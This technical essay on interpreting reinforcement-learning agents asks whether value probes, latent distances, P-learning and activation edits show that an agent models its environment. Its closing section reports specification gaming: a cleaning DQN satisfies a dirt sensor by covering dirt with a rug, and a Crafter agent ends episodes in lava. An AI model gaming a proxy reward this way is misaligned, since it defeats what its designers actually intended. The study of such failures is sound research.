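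A score can also fall without any loss of ability. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes adding a linear layer to a trained image classifier and training that layer to reduce the CKA between its input and output. The CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving a single data point in one of two identical representations reduced their CKA almost to zero.

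Computing the trained score on new states shows whether the arrangement extends beyond the training data, but not whether it is useful. A better test measures something that the loss did not optimize and that the agent could plausibly fail. Albers and colleagues' test with new values of the irrelevant feature qualifies, as does retraining with a frozen encoder after a change in how actions work. Luo and colleagues' unfamiliar backgrounds also qualify if they are hard enough for ordinary agents to fail.

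The best test depends on what the loss trained the latent distances to match. If they were trained to match differences in value, the investigator should change the rewards so that states that had equal value now differ in value, then train a new value head on the frozen encoder. If they were trained to match the bisimulation distance, changing how actions work is a more demanding test, especially if the change makes a previously irrelevant feature matter. In either case, one can train a simple decoder to recover facts that the loss never used, such as the agent's position, as Cloos and colleagues did with their task variables.

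If researchers use a held-out test to choose the weight of the distance loss or when to stop training, that test becomes part of the training target, and they need a new one.

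## Judging claims that the agent understands its environment

Someone who says that an agent understands its environment may mean any of four things, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed beyond comparing latent distances with value differences |
|---|---|
| The latent states carry value. | A simple decoder predicts value from the latent states of new observations. |
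| They group states for reasons that hold in new situations. | The grouping survives changes that remove the shortcuts available in training. |
| The agent encodes how its environment works. | One can recover where each action leads, even among states of equal value. |
| The agent uses that information when it acts. | Changing the information inside the network changes behaviour in the predicted way. |

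### Whether latent states carry value

A DQN's latent states must contain enough information to determine its predicted values, because the value head computes them from the latent state alone. This is true even when the value correlation is low. For example, the corridor encoder that outputs the cell's position has a value correlation of −0.04, but perfect values can still be computed from its output.

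The claim is more informative when it concerns a network that was not trained to predict values, such as a PPO policy network that is separate from the critic. The usual test is to train a probe, a simple decoder that predicts some quantity from the latent state. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, applies this test to PPO agents playing Pong against each other. Some of the probes were supervised, using the value network's predictions as targets. The unsupervised probes received no values and instead used the fact that one player's gain in Pong is the other's loss, so a state worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. They searched for a direction in the activations that gives opposite signs when the same state is seen from each player's side.

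The unsupervised probe found value in the late layers of the value network, but in the policy network it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. These features change sign when the players swap sides, just as value does, so they fit the symmetry equally well. The supervised probes did find value in the policy network, so the network contained information about value, but the ball's position was more prominent. Latent distances in such a network could easily track the ball and correlate poorly with value.

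This study was exploratory. The value network predicted roughly even chances until the ball had passed a player, so there was little variation in value to find. The researchers also did not measure the probes' accuracy.

### Whether the grouping holds in new situations

An agent can predict values accurately in training by methods that fail in new environments. In 2020, researchers trained PPO agents on different numbers of levels from CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed over 99.9% of those levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones, while agents trained on 100,000 levels completed about 99% of new ones. With 100 training levels, the predicted value rose smoothly during each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained. Its latent distances could have tracked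 value differences very well on those training levels.

Keeping some levels out of training can expose such memorisation. A more targeted test changes one feature that ought to matter and checks the response. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, did this with a robot-control model that receives camera images and a written instruction. Although the model is not a value-based agent, a linear probe predicted a quantity much like value, the fraction of the task still to be done, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They then changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, and kept the images the same. The robot was now making no progress on the instructed task, but the probe's output barely changed, so its predictions had apparently depended on the images alone.

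A new probe, trained on a deeper layer with examples of changed instructions, did respond to the changes, but its $R^2$ on ordinary examples was only 0.33. The network therefore contained some information about whether the movement matched the instruction, which the original probe had not detected.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a PPO critic by editing observations from Crafter, a two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. The agent can mine a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. They took 3,483 states in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond, then made versions without the diamond, without the pickaxe and without either. The critic gave the original the highest value in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% expected from a random ranking. The figure was 87.7% in a similar test with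 iron, which requires a stone pickaxe. The critic also gave a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, a higher value than an unripe one in 99.3% of cases.

These results show that the critic responds to the combination of diamond and pickaxe, not just to the diamond. Naderi and colleagues conclude that it has formed an implicit model of the world, but the test does not establish this. In training, the agent had both items every time it mined a diamond and received the reward. A critic could therefore rank the four versions correctly by recognising a combination that comes before reward, without representing the outcome of any action.

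### Value equivalence

Even perfect values may leave out much of how an environment works. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and no other reward. A cell $d$ steps from the goal then has an optimal value of $\gamma^{d-1}$, from which we can work out only the cell's distance from the goal.

Suppose two corridors lead to the goal, one from the left and one from the right. Cells L1 and R1 are next to the goal, and L2 and R2 are one step further out. With a discount factor of 0.9, L1 and R1 are worth 1, and L2 and R2 are worth 0.9. In the real maze, moving towards the goal from L2 leads to L1. In an imaginary maze, the same move leads to R1. The move's Q-value is 0.9 in both mazes, because L1 and R1 are worth the same. An agent with perfect Q-values would therefore behave identically in both, and nobody could work out from its Q-values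 which maze it had learned.

Different models of an environment can give exactly the same values, a property called value equivalence. So although Halvagal and colleagues found that a DQN groups equivalent maze states, the network may have learned only that those states have equal values.

Some agents are designed to learn a value-equivalent model. MuZero plans with a model that predicts how its latent states will change, and it learns this model only to predict rewards, values and good actions. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined MuZero trained on MountainCar with latent states of four numbers. The trained encoder grouped states with similar values. But MuZero's training did not require the latent states predicted by the model to match those the encoder produced from real observations, and when the researchers passed a successful sequence of actions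 through the model, the two sets of latent states ended up in different regions.

Good play does not guarantee an accurate model either. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, took five agents that learn models to predict future observations, froze those models, and trained new policies entirely inside them. In the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21, the new policies did far worse than the original agents. The DIAMOND agent scored 19.7, while the policy trained inside its model scored −9.6. In the models, balls disappeared, moved wrongly or bounced incorrectly off paddles.

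### Recovering a model from Q-values

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked when an agent's Q-values do determine how its environment works. They study agents that learn Q-values for one or more goals, each with its own reward function. For goal $g$, let

$$M_g(s') = r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')$$

be the reward for arriving in state $s'$ plus the discounted value of being there. The Bellman equation then says that an action's Q-value is the average of $M_g$ over the states it may lead to:

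$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M_g(s')$$

Q-learning uses transitions from the environment and adjusts $Q$ until the two sides agree. Letcher and colleagues do the reverse with a method they call P-learning, which keeps $Q$ fixed and adjusts $P$:

1. Freeze the trained agent and start with a guess at where each action leads.
2. Pick a goal, a state and an action.
3. Use the current model to predict the next state.
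4. Compute the reward for that next state plus its discounted value according to the agent, and subtract the agent's Q-value for the original state and action.
5. Adjust the model to reduce this gap, then return to step 2.

The method needs the agent's Q-values and policy, the reward functions and a set of possible states. It does not need any observed transitions from the real environment.

For a finite environment, they also prove where the simplest version of the method ends up. Arrange the values of $M_g(s')$ in a matrix $M$ with one row per goal and one column per state, and let $P_0$ be the starting guess for one state and action. The method converges to

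$$P_\infty = M^{+}Q + (I - M^{+}M)\,P_0$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the ordinary matrix inverse. The second term is the part of the model that the Q-values do not determine, so it keeps whatever the starting guess contained. This suggests a useful check. If different starting guesses lead to different models, the differences did not come from the agent.

### One reward or many

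In a deterministic environment, each action leads to a single next state $s'$, so the Bellman equation reduces to $Q_g(s,a) = M_g(s')$. One can find $s'$ by computing $M_g$ for every state and looking for the value that equals $Q_g(s,a)$, unless two states have the same $M_g$, as L1 and R1 do in the maze. Small rewards for entering the other cells remove the ties. The last column of this table includes rewards of 0.02 for L1, 0.05 for R1, 0.01 for L2 and 0.03 for R2.

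| Possible next cell | $M_g$, reward only at the goal | $M_g$, with small extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 0.90 | 0.920 |
| R1 | 0.90 | 0.950 |
| L2 | 0.81 | 0.838 |
| R2 | 0.81 | 0.885 |

With the extra rewards, moving towards the goal from L2 has a Q-value of 0.92, which matches only L1. Drawing each state's reward at random from a continuous range makes the probability of an exact tie zero. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single reward function that is "generic" in this sense is enough in any finite deterministic environment. The usual reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is not generic.

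The Q-values must also be accurate enough to tell the states apart. In the last column, the closest two cells are 0.03 apart, so no method can guarantee the right answer once errors in the Q-values reach 0.015.

In a stochastic environment, a Q-value may be an average over several states, so matching it to a single state is not enough. Suppose that L1 offered one more action, with a random outcome and a Q-value of 0.935. The action might lead to L1 or R1 with equal probability, or to the goal with probability 0.43 and R2 with probability 0.57, since both give the same average. Each goal gives one equation for the unknown probabilities, so in general finding them takes about as many goals as there are states. Letcher and colleagues prove that this number is enough for almost any choice of reward functions. If an action can lead to only $N$ known states, $N-1$ generic goals are enough, because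 the probabilities must add up to 1.

Learning about more policies or discount factors cannot replace learning about more goals. The paper constructs environments that cannot be identified from any single reward function, even given the Q-values for every policy and discount factor.

Letcher and colleagues tested the method in three versions of a maze with four rooms and 68 cells. They trained new policies entirely inside each recovered model, then measured how well those policies did on new tasks in the real maze.

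| Version of the maze | Training goals | Return on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy: half of all moves go 90 degrees off course | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting: four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the deterministic version, the researchers randomly altered the rewards to prevent ties. In the windy version, they restricted the model to moves between neighbouring cells, so the Q-values did not have to supply that information. In the teleporting version, recovery needed far fewer than the 68 goals that would guarantee it.

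### Accurate models from inaccurate values

The most surprising result comes from Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned Q-values for four goals, each rewarding it for moving its fingertip to a particular position. The Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, where 1 on the usual scale is as bad as always predicting the average. The recovered model's normalised error was only 0.00012. Policies trained inside the model also did nearly as well as optimal ones on goals unlike those in training, such as reaching a particular joint velocity.

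One likely reason is that P-learning depends on how the values of neighbouring states relate to each other, not on whether their overall level is right. An error shared by all states nearly cancels out of the Bellman equation. According to Lyle and colleagues' analysis, this is also why training corrects such errors last.

Letcher and colleagues also applied the method to MountainCar, where the recovered model had a normalised error of 0.0067. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because a physical system changes little in one time step. A model in which the car never moved would have an error of about 0.006 in position, if normalised by the variance. The networks that represent the recovered models also start out predicting almost no change, so the low error might have little to do with what the agent learned. It would help to compare the recovered model with one that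 predicts no change, and with one recovered from an untrained agent.

Two other results are stronger evidence that the agents learned something about their environments. First, planning a route is impossible in a model where nothing moves, so the policies trained inside the recovered models must have relied on something the Q-values supplied. Second, across 42 network sizes in Reacher, agents with higher returns also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

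The researchers also trained a MountainCar agent on velocity goals instead of position goals. The model recovered from this agent was about 42 times closer to the first agent's model than to the true dynamics. They take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode similar models. The two models could also share errors because the same method was used to extract both.

### What a poor value correlation leaves open

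P-learning recovers a model of the environment from the agent's Q-values alone, so the arrangement of the latent states does not affect the result. Stretching some directions of the latent space and adjusting the value head to compensate can turn a positive value correlation into a negative one without changing any Q-value. A poor fit between latent distances and value differences therefore does not show that the agent lacks a model of its environment.

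A good fit between latent distances and value differences does not show that the agent understands its environment. An encoder that merges L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 can have a perfect value correlation, even though nobody could recover the maze's layout from the Q-values for that goal.

Readers can also disagree about whether an agent "encodes" a model just because the model can be recovered from its Q-values. One could reconstruct much of a road network from a table of travel times from every town to many destinations, although the table contains no map. Similarly, P-learning shows that the Q-values contain enough information to work out where actions lead, but not that any part of the network computes this. The results also do not cover partially observable environments, and the researchers have not tested the method on very large finite ones. A DQN trained on a single Atari score is quite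 different from the agents they studied.

### From finding information to showing that the agent uses it

A probe can find information that has no effect on behaviour. For example, Dumas and colleagues' supervised probes found information about value in the policy network, but this does not show that the policy relied on it. Testing this requires changing that information inside the network and observing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

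*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one such method, called amnesic probing. If a linear probe reads a property along direction $w$, one removes that direction from the latent state:

$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If the agent does much worse after a property is removed from its latent representation, the property probably mattered. The removal may leave traces of the property or damage other information, so removing a random direction is a sensible control.

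In a DQN with a linear head, one can sometimes predict whether the agent can use a piece of information, because some directions of the latent space affect no Q-value. Information in such a direction may be easy to decode and may account for large latent distances, but the agent cannot use it at that layer.

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes how Jenner and colleagues used it on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They found that the network encoded the best move several turns ahead, and that in some positions its choice depended on this information.

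Bhardwaj and colleagues tried a third approach, adding a signal instead of removing or replacing one. They shifted the robot model's activations so that the probe indicated more progress. Later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot did not switch to the actions it normally takes later in the task. The signal that the probe read therefore did not steer behaviour, though the network might still use progress in some form that this edit did not reach.

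The CoinRun researchers found clearer evidence of use. They identified features in a hidden layer that responded to particular objects, then edited the weights to make the agent blind to some of them. These are the percentages of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause:

| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
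| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly increased the kind of failure it was meant to cause, so the agent had been using those features to avoid the objects. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the edit left intact.

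### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent can recognise a buzzsaw without knowing where its actions lead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested the more demanding claim that an agent with no built-in model of its environment had learned to plan. They count such an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Its network has a grid-shaped memory that matches the board and performs three rounds of computation before each move.

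For each square, linear probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better with the agent's memory than with the raw observation, so the network had computed some of what they decoded. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the range over the network's three layers, with vectors from untrained probes as a control.

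| Edit | Trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's own route | 90% to 99% | 28% to 34% |
| Change the route of a box | 56% to 81% | 4% to 32% |

The edits changed the agent's behaviour over a whole episode, in the direction the probe's labels predicted. This is much stronger evidence that the agent uses the signal than the fact that a probe can read it.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how a similar Sokoban network builds its plans. They found 59 "path channels" in its memory that store future moves. Clearing the information these channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by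 41.3%.

The weights connecting these channels extend a path by one square in the direction of each move, so they encode part of how actions change positions. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened these weights, which enabled the agent to solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. In this case, the information about the environment can be located in the network, and changing it affects what the agent can do.

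These networks can repeat a computation before acting, which an ordinary DQN cannot. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network without this kind of memory, but it is unclear how common such planning is.

An investigator could apply a similar test to latent distances in a value-based agent. The investigator would choose two states with similar values but different best actions, then move one latent state towards the other only along the direction that encodes the suspected difference. If the agent switches to the other state's action, and equally large moves in random directions do not cause this switch, the distance between the two states reflects something the agent uses.

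### Values under a flawed reward

A predicted value is an estimate of the reward used in training, which may not be what the designer wanted. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a DQN to clean a small room with four patches of dirt. The reward came from a sensor that counted cells that did not look dirty. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The trained agent scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor but never delivered any dirt to the bin.

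Two states of this room might differ only in whether one patch of dirt is under a rug or in the bin. Both states lead to the same future reward from the sensor, so their value difference is zero. An encoder could give them the same latent state and still have a perfect value correlation, even though it would have lost the one fact the designer cared about.

The PPO agent in Crafter shows that an agent can make accurate predictions and still seem not to understand its environment. It ended 69% of 10,000 episodes by walking into lava. Each loss of health reduced its reward by 0.1 points, but death by lava carried no penalty. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's prediction was negative in 72% of cases. In those cases, ending the episode was better than continuing under the reward the agent had learned from. When Naderi and colleagues added a 2-point penalty for dying, the agent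 stopped walking into lava.

If the designer can measure the intended objective in a simulator, it helps to compute a second set of values from it for the same policy and compare both sets with the latent distances. In the cleaning task, the second set would be based on deliveries to the bin instead of clean-looking cells. Pairs of states with equal values under the training reward but different values under the intended objective are the most useful to inspect, because training on the flawed reward does not directly train the encoder to separate them.
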